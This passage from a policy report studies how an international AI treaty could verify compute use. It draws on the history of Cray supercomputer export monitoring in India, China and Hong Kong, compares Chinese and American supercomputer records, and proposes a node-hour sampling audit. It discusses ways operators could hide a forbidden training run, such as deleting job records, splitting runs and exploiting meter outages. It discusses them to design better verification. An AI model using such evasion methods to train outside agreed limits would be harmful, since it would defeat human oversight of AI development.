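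Remote users made this harder. BIS told exporters to state whether anyone would use the machine remotely, from where, and with how much access. If remote users had full access and weren't tied to one application, each site could need its own addition to the plan. For a machine like Frontier or LUMI, whose users work at institutions in many countries, that could mean hundreds of additions. The NSF had already told the State Department's 1985 meeting that there were too many remote terminals to secure, and suggested instead protecting the front-end computers that users go through to reach the supercomputer.

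American officials disagreed about whether an open network made misuse more or less likely. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that opposed many supercomputer sales, describes a dispute over a Cray for university scientists in Israel. The company argued that bomb designers wouldn't want to reveal their data and software on an open network. One official replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Department of Energy eventually supported selling the Cray but opposed some smaller computers, because it thought scientists secretly working on a bomb were less likely to be caught on the smaller machines.

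### India's weather computer

India was not under the CoCom embargo, but it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union. India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150.

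One forecast a day would have left 19 hours for other work. A real weather service could have run its declared model every morning and lent the machine to weapons designers every night, so good forecasts alone would not have shown that India was keeping its promise. The Americans also had to know how the computer was used during the remaining hours.

At first the United States wanted Americans to operate the supercomputer in India and make surprise inspections. India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. The two governments kept the terms of their tentative agreement secret. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that negotiators on both sides had made concessions beyond their instructions.

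The governments also disagreed about the model. India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, with two processors, but the United States would release only the X-MP/14, with one. An Indian official complained that such an offer would show little sensitivity to Indian concerns. The two countries signed agreements in October 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported a price of $20 million. In *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, a minister said that the smaller model met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one.

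Selling the smaller machine limited how much computing anyone could do in a given time, even if monitors missed misuse. The limit restricted weather forecasting as well as weapons design, since the same processor could run both. The limits on numerical precision in MIRI's draft treaty apply this idea more selectively.

India signed the purchase contract on 5 May 1988, along with an agreement for software and hardware maintenance (Rajya Sabha (1988)). The weather centre, NCMRWF, dates the machine's dedication to 25 March 1989. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had written to President Reagan that he hoped for a quick upgrade (National Security Archive (1987)). India therefore had reasons besides monitoring to keep its promise, since it might have lost the upgrade, and perhaps Cray's help with repairs, if it had broken it.

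### Who watched, and what they found

The Americans seem to have kept some presence at the weather centre even though they had dropped their demand to operate the machine. *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 Indian magazine article by Martin and Raghuram, says that the Cray was "under direct US security till 1994" and that the United States barred its use in space and nuclear research. It is unclear whether the guards were officials or Cray employees, which logs they kept, and how often anyone read them.

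The best evidence that the restrictions had some effect comes from Indian complaints. In May 1992, the Times of India reported that engineers working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had tried and failed to get access to the weather computer for "urgent calculations". Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards worked, according to Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), a Washington Post article.

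Cray was trying to sell India a second machine and had good reason to present the story that way. But the newspaper meant the story as a complaint about "American highhandedness", which makes it more believable. It shows that the controls stopped people who openly asked for time, but gives little evidence of whether they would have stopped a forecaster who quietly ran a missile engineer's program under his own name.

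There seems to be no published finding on whether anyone broke the terms. The United States relaxed its embargo on supercomputers for India in the following years, which it probably would not have done if its monitors had caught something serious. This is weak evidence because the rules were loosening for many countries.

### The Cray that never reached Bangalore

The second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the American and Indian governments argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for weapons work. According to a reposted trade report, *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), the United States proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute, and India balked. India gave up on the deal in December 1992.

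The institute was probably harder to monitor than the weather centre. Forecasters run a familiar model on a regular schedule, so an unfamiliar job should stand out. A research institute has users from many fields whose programs change all the time. In this respect, Frontier resembles the Bangalore institute much more than the weather centre.

Meanwhile, India had paid for its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, cost $350,000 and had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. India could use it in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. A Cray representative said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers.

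A timeline from the NCBS Archives (1995) shows that Indian engineers demonstrated a parallel computer, Flosolver, in 1986, before the United States had agreed to sell India a Cray. The Param was a poorer substitute for a Cray than its speed suggests. According to Martin and Raghuram, an engineer who had helped move the weather centre's programs to the Param said that its results were inexact and its performance unstable, although he had since joined the company that owned Cray. The Param's developers disputed his account. In 1996, India's main nuclear research centre, which had also built its own machine, was still planning to buy a Cray.

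Even so, the case suggests that strict terms on the use of a foreign machine may lead a government to do its sensitive work on a domestic one. The seller's monitors could then correctly confirm the declared use of the Cray but learn nothing about the computing that worried their government.

### Weather forecasting in China and Hong Kong

China accepted stronger monitoring than India did, at least on paper. In January 1993, the outgoing Bush administration licensed a $2 million Cray for China's weather service over the Defense Department's objections, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Choice Signals Pressure for Rights in China* reported. Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton* identified the machine as an M92, capable of 650 million calculations a second.

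In November 1993, President Clinton planned to announce an agreement in principle on a $10 million Cray for the same service. A White House official said that China had accepted an "unprecedented security regime" with "continuous monitoring", but wouldn't say how it would work (Los Angeles Times' *Executives Press Clinton to Smooth U.S.-China Ties*). It is unclear whether this machine replaced the earlier one or supplemented it.

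A declassified American assessment, now at the National Security Archive, considered China's home-built Galaxy-II adequate for medium-range weather forecasting. A Cray would be faster, more reliable and easier to use, and Chinese forecasters could share software with the many foreign centres that had one. China apparently thought these advantages justified accepting a foreign monitor in a weather office.

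The most concrete terms come from Hong Kong, whose Observatory also bought a Cray. Tech Monitor reported that the machine would sit behind a glazed wall, that closed-circuit cameras would film it around the clock, and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. The rules barred even the senior scientific officer for forecasting. The United States wanted to be sure that China didn't use the machine for other purposes.

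Cameras can record who approaches a machine, but not what its processors are doing. In Hong Kong, the short list of users was the main safeguard against access by weapons designers. A treaty auditor could use cameras to monitor a room where someone might tamper with a power meter, but couldn't apply such a short list to a machine with thousands of remote users.

### Why visits replaced continuous monitoring

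Safeguards of this kind made sense while supercomputers were rare. Export officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1993, the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000, according to Johnston in the Nonproliferation Review. *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (HPC Select News, 1993) adds that the limit for unrestricted export rose from 12.5 MTOPS to 194.

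Even the new level soon looked low. By 1999, the US government expected single chips above 2,000 MTOPS to be on sale by the end of that year or early 2000, according to a statement published by BIS. Tens of thousands of computers would then have met the 1995 definition of a high-performance computer, too many for any government to put a guard or a camera beside each one.

An AI agreement could run into the same problem. If chips keep improving, smaller and smaller machines will cross MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100 chips. The parties would then have to inspect more sites or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold would leave more unmonitored computing power available to anyone who wanted to split up a training run.

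Officials had started to reduce the safeguards as well. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* describes a State Department proposal to require only "minimal safeguards" of buyers in some countries, including China. In 1996, the government relaxed its export rules further, before it had worked out how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers for military purposes, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.

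Congress responded with a law that let the government review proposed exports and require a licence. Most exports still went ahead without one. Exporters proposed 938 sales to apparently civilian users in countries of concern, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. The reviews led to 101 licence applications. The government approved 16, refused 6 and returned the other 79 without action (GAO).

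Computers could also become more powerful after delivery. In 1994, IBM installed a computer under licence at an Indian institute that could perform 1.4 billion operations per second. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, two unlicensed upgrades in 1997 raised this to 5.8 billion, about four times the licensed speed. An inspector who relied on the original papers would have underestimated the machine's capacity, just as an auditor who missed three new cabinets would underestimate Frontier's.

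### What the visits found

The new law required the Department of Commerce to visit every high-performance computer exported to these countries after 18 November 1997, a check known as a post-shipment verification. In the 1998 fiscal year, exporters shipped 390 computers that needed a visit, and Commerce completed 104 visits, or 27%. It reported all 104 as favourable, meaning that the visitor had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export.

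The completed visits do not show that all 390 computers were probably in order, because the checked computers were not a random sample. Almost two thirds of the 286 computers without a completed visit had gone to China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Nearly half of all the exported computers were therefore unchecked and in the country that worried Congress most. The law also set no deadline for a visit.

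One visit that was still incomplete did find a possible diversion of two computers to a military user. A visitor who expects to find a machine at a university has a good chance of noticing that it is missing or that soldiers are using it, but is much less likely to notice that a professor used it for weapons research the previous month. The visits confirmed where the computers were, but Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, said that the visits "as traditionally conducted" did not verify what the computers did.

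In an AI agreement, that would help stop a state from moving a declared machine to a hidden site, but it wouldn't rule out a forbidden training run on a machine that stayed where it was. On Frontier, such a run could take 57 hours, and a visitor who came once a year and looked only at the hardware would almost certainly miss it.

China also limited the visits. Commerce didn't visit any computers exported there before the two governments reached an arrangement in June 1998. According to the House Select Committee's *Concerns Over High Performance*, from a congressional inquiry into Chinese acquisition of American technology, China insisted on these terms:

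- The arrangement was not binding.
- Chinese ministries, rather than American officials, would carry out any check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China decided when a check took place, and whether to allow it.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived.

The committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". For an AI treaty, the six-month limit would be the most damaging of these. An operator could run only climate models until the limit passed, then train any AI model it wanted for as long as the machine lasted.

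Later reviews found similar gaps. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that Commerce approved 26,340 licences for dual-use goods in three years, 28% of them for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia, but checked few of those exports. Commerce's inspector general still found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to Russia and Belarus for checks (Commerce OIG 2026). Part of the reason may be the labour involved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes on-site inspections as effective but too labour-intensive for routine use.

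### Terms that equal powers might accept

India and China accepted monitoring because they wanted to buy supercomputers. If they refused, the seller could keep the machine, as Cray did with the one for Bangalore. A treaty between powers that build their own supercomputers would have no seller who could withhold a machine. Each side would have to let the other monitor machines it already owned, in exchange for the right to monitor the other side's.

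The American government had trouble applying its own rules at home, even when its allies asked it to. When the United States negotiated with Japan in 1984, it lacked a "no access" rule for domestic supercomputers and promised to address this. Officials then tried to write a restriction on Soviet and Chinese researchers into the contracts of new university computing centres. Physics Today reported in 1985 that the universities had refused to sign and the NSF had backed down. The centres agreed only to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted, and one kept the option of withdrawing.

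At the State Department's meeting in August 1985, every agency except DOE and the White House science office agreed to a strict ban for machines that the government owned and ran. Those two said they hadn't been briefed on the threat, and the agencies postponed the decision. The State Department papers warned that Japan and West Germany might not keep to the arrangement unless the United States took at least this step. American officials would probably find it much harder to admit foreign inspectors, given how much trouble they had agreeing to exclude foreign scientists.

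Reciprocity could provide some of the leverage the seller used to have. If China shut American inspectors out of a computing centre, the United States could shut Chinese inspectors out of Oak Ridge, and both governments would lose information they wanted. But inspectors would also learn about the other side's machines. The controls in the 1980s were partly meant to stop Soviet visitors from learning how supercomputers worked by using them, and two countries competing in AI would have the same worry about each other's inspectors.

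Weather computers might be the easiest place to try such an arrangement. Forecasters run known programs on a schedule, and the American and Chinese weather services would have few secrets to protect in them. Success there would still not solve the problem for general research machines, on which many scientists run different programs every day. The United States and India couldn't agree on terms for those machines.

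## State-run supercomputers in China and the United States

In the 1980s, China had to accept foreign monitoring to import fast computers. The machines stood in glass rooms, and foreign staff held the keys and vetted the data, according to *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), from the Communist Party's People's Daily Online. The article describes this experience as a driving force behind China's own supercomputers. One of them, LineShine in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines, since June 2026.

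No foreign seller can set conditions on how LineShine or Frontier is used. If either government declared that its machine was used only for science, it would be vouching for a computer on its own territory, and its own institutions would have chosen the projects and kept the records. To check the declaration, other states would have to start with what those institutions make public.

### China's national centres

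China has national supercomputing centres in at least seven cities: Changsha, Guangzhou, Jinan, Shenzhen, Tianjin, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the Shenzhen centre in 2009. Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, directs both the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centres and was chief designer of the LineShine supercomputer, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Inspectors who asked the Guangzhou centre to confirm the Shenzhen centre's accounts would therefore be asking the same director.

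It isn't clear who owns LineShine. The centre designed and built it with a company called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners. American export officials treat the company's name as an alias of the centre. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* repeats a report that the project had no public funding, but doesn't identify the source. Under a treaty, a named owner would have to sign for the machine and answer questions about it.

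In China, researchers and firms seem to get time by arrangement with each centre, often as paying customers. There seems to be no public list of awards like INCITE's and no yearly account of node-hours like Oak Ridge's. Some centres may review proposals carefully, but an outsider can't tell what share of a machine's time was allocated through review or who the reviewers were.

The centres and the state media publicise what the machines are for. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists ocean science, drug discovery, brain science and several other fields, along with "scientific AI and large-model inference" (inference means running a trained model). People's Daily Online reports that LineShine has supported 22 applications that each used more than 10 million processor cores.

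The most detailed account is *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500. It describes a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds that took 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes, or about 463,000 node-hours. That is 0.2% of what the whole machine could deliver in a year. Even if all 22 large applications had each used that much, they would account for only about 5% of a year's capacity. The examples show that LineShine has done some serious science, but they leave nearly all its time undescribed.

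Dongarra also writes that the machine supports AI training, which isn't on Xinhua's list. One team used it to train models with billions of parameters that predict the forces between atoms. Xinhua probably just gave a few examples, and such training could easily be lawful under a treaty. But a declaration that left out training would omit the one activity the treaty limits.

### Could LineShine train a forbidden model?

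LineShine has no GPUs. Its processors do AI arithmetic in special built-in units, and it ranks fourth on a benchmark that relies on low-precision arithmetic, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Tom's Hardware concludes that LineShine is not a world-leading machine for AI training.

The machine would still be fast enough to exceed MIRI's proposed cap. Each node has a peak speed of about 480 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each node ran at a third of that speed, as assumed above for Frontier, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 million node-hours. The whole machine could finish it in a little over three days, compared with 57 hours on Frontier. A third may be an underestimate, since Dongarra reports that some programs use more than 40% of the capacity of the units that would do most of the computing.

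An auditor couldn't balance LineShine's node-hours using published sources, because they disagree about the number of nodes. Tom's Hardware gives 20,480, while a table in Dongarra's report gives 22,680, which fits the core count in the TOP500 entry. The smaller figure may be the number of nodes that several of the large scientific runs used. But the 2,200 nodes that make up the difference could complete a run at MIRI's cap in about 33 days.

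### Leaving the TOP500

Chinese supercomputers led the ranking in 2010 (Tianhe-1), from 2013 to 2015 (Tianhe-2), and in 2016 and 2017 (Sunway TaihuLight). Chinese operators then stopped submitting their fastest machines. insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, but Tom's Hardware puts it around 2021. The dates may differ partly because operators didn't announce a withdrawal and older machines stayed on the list.

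In 2022, a Chinese scientist involved in the work, who asked not to be named, said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results.

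By then China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers, which can do at least 10^18 operations per second, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. They were Tianhe-3, a new Sunway machine called OceanLight, and one from Sugon, a manufacturer backed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tianhe-3 and OceanLight became known abroad through papers that Chinese scientists entered for the Gordon Bell Prize. A paper on a large simulation has to state how fast the simulation ran and on how many processors, so foreign specialists could estimate the size of the machine.

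China's computer scientists also publish a list of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers, but it omits the exascale machines. The list's combined speed rose from 1.398 exaflops (1.398 × 10^18 operations per second) in 2023 to only 1.406 in 2024, and it identifies the organisation behind one of the largest entries only as "Server Provider", according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. LineShine alone reached 2.198 exaflops two years later.

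Most observers think the purpose was to avoid further American sanctions. According to Asia Financial's summary, Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that China had faster machines than the best American ones but feared a tougher response if it boasted about them. This makes the decision to submit LineShine more surprising. Tom's Hardware suggests that the operators had less to lose because the design is entirely Chinese, so the United States can't cut off the parts. The Shenzhen centre had also been on an American blacklist since 2021.

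China's return to the TOP500 ranking has been selective so far. In the November 2026 edition, LineShine was still first and "no other big system from China was reported" (TOP500, 2026). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still missing. An inspector could reasonably ask about both by name, since Chinese scientists have published work done on them. A machine that did only secret work would appear in neither the ranking nor the papers, so the inspector wouldn't know to ask about it.

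### The American allegations

The US Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under special licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, along with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built their Tianhe computers with American chips. According to the notice, two of these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". One of them, Tianhe-2, ranked first in the TOP500 at the time.

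The government added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou to the US Entity List in April 2021, together with three chip companies. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that the seven organisations were involved in activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It didn't specify which allegation applied to which centre. Officials would now refuse licences by default, whereas they had promised a case-by-case review for the centres listed in 2015.

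These are allegations, and the notices don't set out the evidence. A committee of several departments, including DOE, can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation acts against American interests or might do so. That standard may be sensible for refusing to sell chips, but it would be too low to establish that a state had broken a treaty. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the 2021 decision by saying that supercomputing is vital to many modern weapons, according to TechSpot's *US adds seven more Chinese supercomputing entities to blacklist*. Her argument is about what supercomputers can do, so it would apply equally to a centre that used them only to forecast the weather.

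The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) claims that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users, and that a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned another supercomputer developer, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute. It also alleges that NUDT had kept buying goods under another name and from four addresses that weren't on the list. If that is true, it is evidence that NUDT deliberately concealed who bought the parts, though not what the finished computer did.

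Chinese state media present the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. People's Daily Online refers to "severe technological blockades", and *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes experts who praise LineShine for overcoming foreign constraints. The People's Daily article doesn't address the claim that the centres helped the military.

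Even if the American claims are correct, they don't suggest a breach of MIRI's proposed cap, which applies only to training runs. But a centre that simulated nuclear explosions would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from its job records, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether it was hiding weapons work or an AI model. A treaty might therefore work better if each state moved its military computing to separate machines and declared the rest fully open.

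The Entity List also gives China a reason to declare as little as possible. If a centre reveals a new machine and then loses access to foreign parts, other centres will conclude that they should keep theirs secret. The parties to a treaty would probably have to promise not to use declarations for export controls. China might not believe such a promise, although the promise matters less for machines like LineShine that don't depend on American parts.

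### What the American programmes leave out

The United States publishes much more about Frontier and Aurora, the only two machines that INCITE is offering for 2027. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer in the TOP500, for classified nuclear weapons work, and INCITE and ALCC do not allocate time on it.

DOE helps decide how time is divided even on the open machines, since it approves INCITE's projects and runs ALCC. INCITE's published guidance doesn't describe any power for DOE to redirect hours after an award. But under that guidance INCITE gets only "up to" 60% of the time, so DOE could presumably give it less without breaking a stated rule.

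The largest recent change is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the energy secretary to combine DOE's supercomputers, secure cloud systems and scientific data in one platform. The platform must support "large-scale model training", and one of its purposes is to train foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. A true statement that the platform's computers are used for science could therefore still cover a training run above MIRI's cap.

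The order gave the secretary 90 days, until late February 2026, to identify the computing available to the mission, including any that industry partners could provide. It doesn't require the secretary to publish the result. It doesn't mention peer review or reserve a share of hours for the mission on Frontier or any other machine. The secretary sets the priorities, starting from a list of at least 20 scientific and technical challenges that the White House reviews and expands.

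Genesis projects could still use the existing programmes. A team could apply to INCITE or ALCC like anyone else, or a centre's director could give it discretionary time, which Berrill and colleagues note already includes the centres' "strategic programs". In any of these cases, a node-hour balance on Frontier would include the mission's jobs. The auditor would lose the independent proposal and review that might explain why a job needed so many hours.

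The mission's own reports would add little information. Every year, the secretary must report to the president on the platform's condition, its users, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. The first report is due in November 2026. The order doesn't require the secretary to report the hours each project used or the size of any model trained.

Some of the new computing will come from machines that DOE shares with companies. In October 2025, DOE announced AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, to be built with firms including AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. The executive order doesn't set how the government and its partners divide computing time, so an inspector would have to find that in the contracts. INCITE's 2027 round doesn't include any of these machines.

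This would be a bigger problem for an auditor than the sharing of LUMI, whose European and national shares are known and are both allocated by public bodies. A company with a share of an American machine might use it to train a commercial model and regard the details as trade secrets, which the secretary must protect under the order. DOE could then give a complete and honest account of its own hours while the forbidden run took place during the company's hours.

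DOE also wants work to move more easily between sites. *OLCF's Advanced Computing Ecosystem (ACE)*, a report from Oak Ridge, describes plans for an American Science Cloud that would connect the department's computers, experiments and data. A project might then start on one laboratory's machine and continue on another's. Each scheduler would still record its own part, but an auditor would need common project names across the laboratories to match the records of a single training run.

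Darío Gil is responsible for much of the old system and for the new one. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that he is DOE's under secretary for science and also directs the Genesis Mission. The Office of Science, which manages ALCC, is in his part of the department. This is an ordinary way to run a government programme, but a foreign inspector couldn't treat the two sets of records as independent.

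### The two public records compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exascale machines made public | LineShine in the TOP500; OceanLight and Tianhe-3 known from scientific papers | Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, all in the TOP500 |
| Time under peer review | Apparently no published share | On Frontier and Aurora, up to 60% through INCITE and 30% through ALCC; no share set for Genesis |
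| Usage figures | Examples of large applications, but apparently no yearly totals | Yearly totals by programme for Frontier; none required by the Genesis order |
| Foreign users | Apparently no published figures | INCITE open to applicants from any country; strict vetting for Genesis |
| Foreign reviewers | Apparently no published figures | Usually 10% to 15% of INCITE's panels |

The American record is clearly better than the Chinese one for the two open machines. For Genesis and the machines shared with companies, the two records are much closer, because the order states what the computing is for but not how anyone outside the government could check this.

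Scientists submitted 14 entries based on work on LineShine for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and six became finalists. An international computing society awards the prizes, so people outside China have also examined the claims. But they would have judged the calculations described in the papers, and would have had no reason to ask how the machine was used during the rest of the year.

Not every gap in the Chinese column is evidence of concealment. The benchmark results seem to have been withheld deliberately, since at least one scientist said so and others told Dongarra the same. But Chinese scientists published papers about two of the unlisted machines, which suggests that those machines were not meant to be secret. Listing on the TOP500 is also voluntary, and most large AI clusters owned by American companies aren't on it either.

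The missing usage figures are even weaker evidence. Oak Ridge publishes its totals because DOE requires a yearly assessment of the centre's performance. A Chinese centre without such a requirement might keep equally good records but have had no reason to release them. According to Dongarra, LineShine has a scheduler that manages jobs from start to finish, so it almost certainly has job records. Inspectors would need access to those records, which China could grant confidentially.

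Oak Ridge published its 2024 accounts before any treaty existed, so inspectors could compare a future declaration with figures that nobody had prepared for them. Later access to LineShine's records would not provide this advantage, because the centre would hand them over already knowing what the inspectors were looking for.

Either government could limit its declaration to the machines and hours that suit it, and its existing publications would not prevent this. China could declare LineShine and leave out OceanLight and Tianhe-3, as it does now in its TOP500 submissions. The United States could declare the hours that INCITE and ALCC award on Frontier and Aurora, and leave out the machines it shares with companies.

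## What an outside auditor could check

Suppose a government declares a supercomputer, hands over its records and admits an auditor who works for the other parties to the treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would class most of the auditor's methods as "access-dependent", because they need the approval of the country under suspicion. Nobody seems to have audited a supercomputer in this way, but ordinary auditing and recent proposals for AI data centres suggest a procedure:

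1. Count the nodes.
2. Close the node-hour balance.
3. Draw node-hours at random.
4. Trace each one to a job, a project, a milestone, a program and an output.
5. Re-run part of some jobs.
6. Compare the results with power and network measurements that the operator doesn't control.

### Counting nodes and closing the balance

The auditor starts with the hardware, because every later figure is a share of it. Frontier has 77 cabinets of 128 nodes, so a small team could count the cabinets in a morning, open a few at random and compare serial numbers with the purchase records. The team would have to repeat the count whenever the operator adds or removes nodes. Between visits, seals and cameras could show whether anyone had changed the hardware. The IAEA uses both to maintain "continuity of knowledge" while its inspectors are away.

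Frontier's node count multiplied by the hours in 2024 gives about 85 million node-hours. An auditor could check whether the hours used, idle and lost to outages add up to this total, as they should in principle.

Frontier's published figures, though, always add up to the available time, even if jobs are missing from the log, because idle time is calculated as the available time minus the time that jobs used. If the operator deleted a job of 500,000 node-hours from the log, idle time would rise by 500,000 node-hours and the total would still be right. The balance can be used to test for missing jobs only when someone measures idle time separately.

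### How nuclear inspectors treat the remainder

Nuclear inspectors do have a separate measurement, because they can weigh what is in the store. They call the difference between the books and the store "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 1,000 kg, receives 300 and ships 280 should have 1,020 kg. If inspectors find 1,017, the MUF is 3 kg.

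Inspectors interpret those 3 kg according to the type of plant. If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero and any other figure needs investigating. If the plant handles powders and liquids, inspectors expect some MUF because no measurement is exact, so they work out how large the measurement errors could be and judge the MUF against that. The rules quoted in *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983) require their conclusion to state the MUF and its limits of accuracy.

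This works badly at very large plants. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. A bomb takes only a tiny percentage of a big plant's yearly throughput, and the measurement error may be that large. Frontier has the same problem, since a training run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.7% of its yearly computing capacity.

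Node-hours should be as easy to account for as fuel rods, because both nodes and hours can be counted. In practice the count will be somewhat uncertain, since nodes fail halfway through a job and staff may disagree about when an outage began. An auditor could follow nuclear practice by publishing the number of unexplained node-hours with an estimate of its uncertainty, and then compare the result with the 560,000 node-hours of a forbidden run. A remainder of 50,000, give or take 20,000, would be untidy but too small to include such a run, whereas zero, give or take 600,000, would look better but provide much less assurance, because the uncertainty is larger than the run.

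If a seal breaks or a camera stops, the IAEA measures the material again, but an auditor can't remeasure node-hours. Frontier could finish a run at the cap in 57 hours, so a meter that failed from Friday evening to Monday morning might leave a permanent gap in the record long enough to hide one. Two independent meters on each supply would be a sensible precaution.

Research reactors may be a closer nuclear parallel. The IAEA measures the temperature and flow of a reactor's coolant to calculate how much power it produced, which can reveal that someone used it to make undeclared material. Frontier is also water-cooled, so similar instruments could estimate how heavily it was used.

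### Drawing node-hours

The auditor has to take a sample because nobody could trace 85 million node-hours one by one. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, defines sampling as testing part of an account to evaluate the whole.

An audit's results depend heavily on what the auditor samples from. If the auditor samples from the operator's list of jobs, no draw can find a job the operator deleted. Sampling from the list also gives every job the same chance of being drawn, whatever its size. If a month's list has 10,000 one-node jobs and a training run split into 12 large ones, 44 draws would include any part of the training run only about 5% of the time.

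The auditor should sample from the machine's node-hours, not from the operator's job records. If the sample included node 6,112 from 3 to 4 a.m. on 9 March, the operator would have to account for that node in that hour, even if the job's record had been deleted. Large jobs would also come up more often, in proportion to the node-hours they used.

Let f be the fraction of node-hours that the operator or a user has misdeclared, and d the probability that the auditor recognises a misdeclared hour after drawing it. One draw then catches the deception with probability fd and misses it with probability 1 − fd. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n draws catches it is:

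1 − (1 − fd)^n

The table gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance on Frontier. It uses Frontier's 2024 node-hours, excluding outages, and the earlier estimate of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour.

| Size of hidden run | f | Draws if d = 1 | Draws if d = 0.5 | Draws if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.6% | 44 | 89 | about 450 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed cap) | 0.66% | about 450 | about 900 | about 4,500 |
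| 10^23 FLOP (its limit for further training of an existing model) | 0.066% | about 4,500 | about 9,000 | about 45,000 |

A few hundred good checks a year could expose a run at the cap. The last row looks impractical unless most of the checking is automatic. The auditor should also add the outages, but they barely change these numbers (457 draws instead of 450). The efficiency of the hidden run matters more. If the cheater somehow matched Frontier's best benchmark result, the run would need only 240,000 node-hours, and the auditor would need about 1,040 draws.

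The size of the machine affects the number of draws needed only through f. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the same formula with perfect recognition and calculates that 3,000 clean checks limit false reports to 0.1% with 95% confidence, however much computing the auditor monitors. China's LineShine has more than twice as many nodes as Frontier, but about 350 draws would be enough there, because its nodes are slower at training and a run at the cap would take up a larger share of its year.

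Auditing every month would take hardly any more draws than auditing once a year. A run that fits inside one month takes 8% of that month's node-hours, so 37 draws would give a 95% chance of catching it. Monthly audits would therefore need 444 draws over the year, and the auditor would learn of a January run by February. If the cheater spread the run evenly over 12 months, the same 444 draws would still give about a 95% chance of catching it.

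### What the formula leaves out

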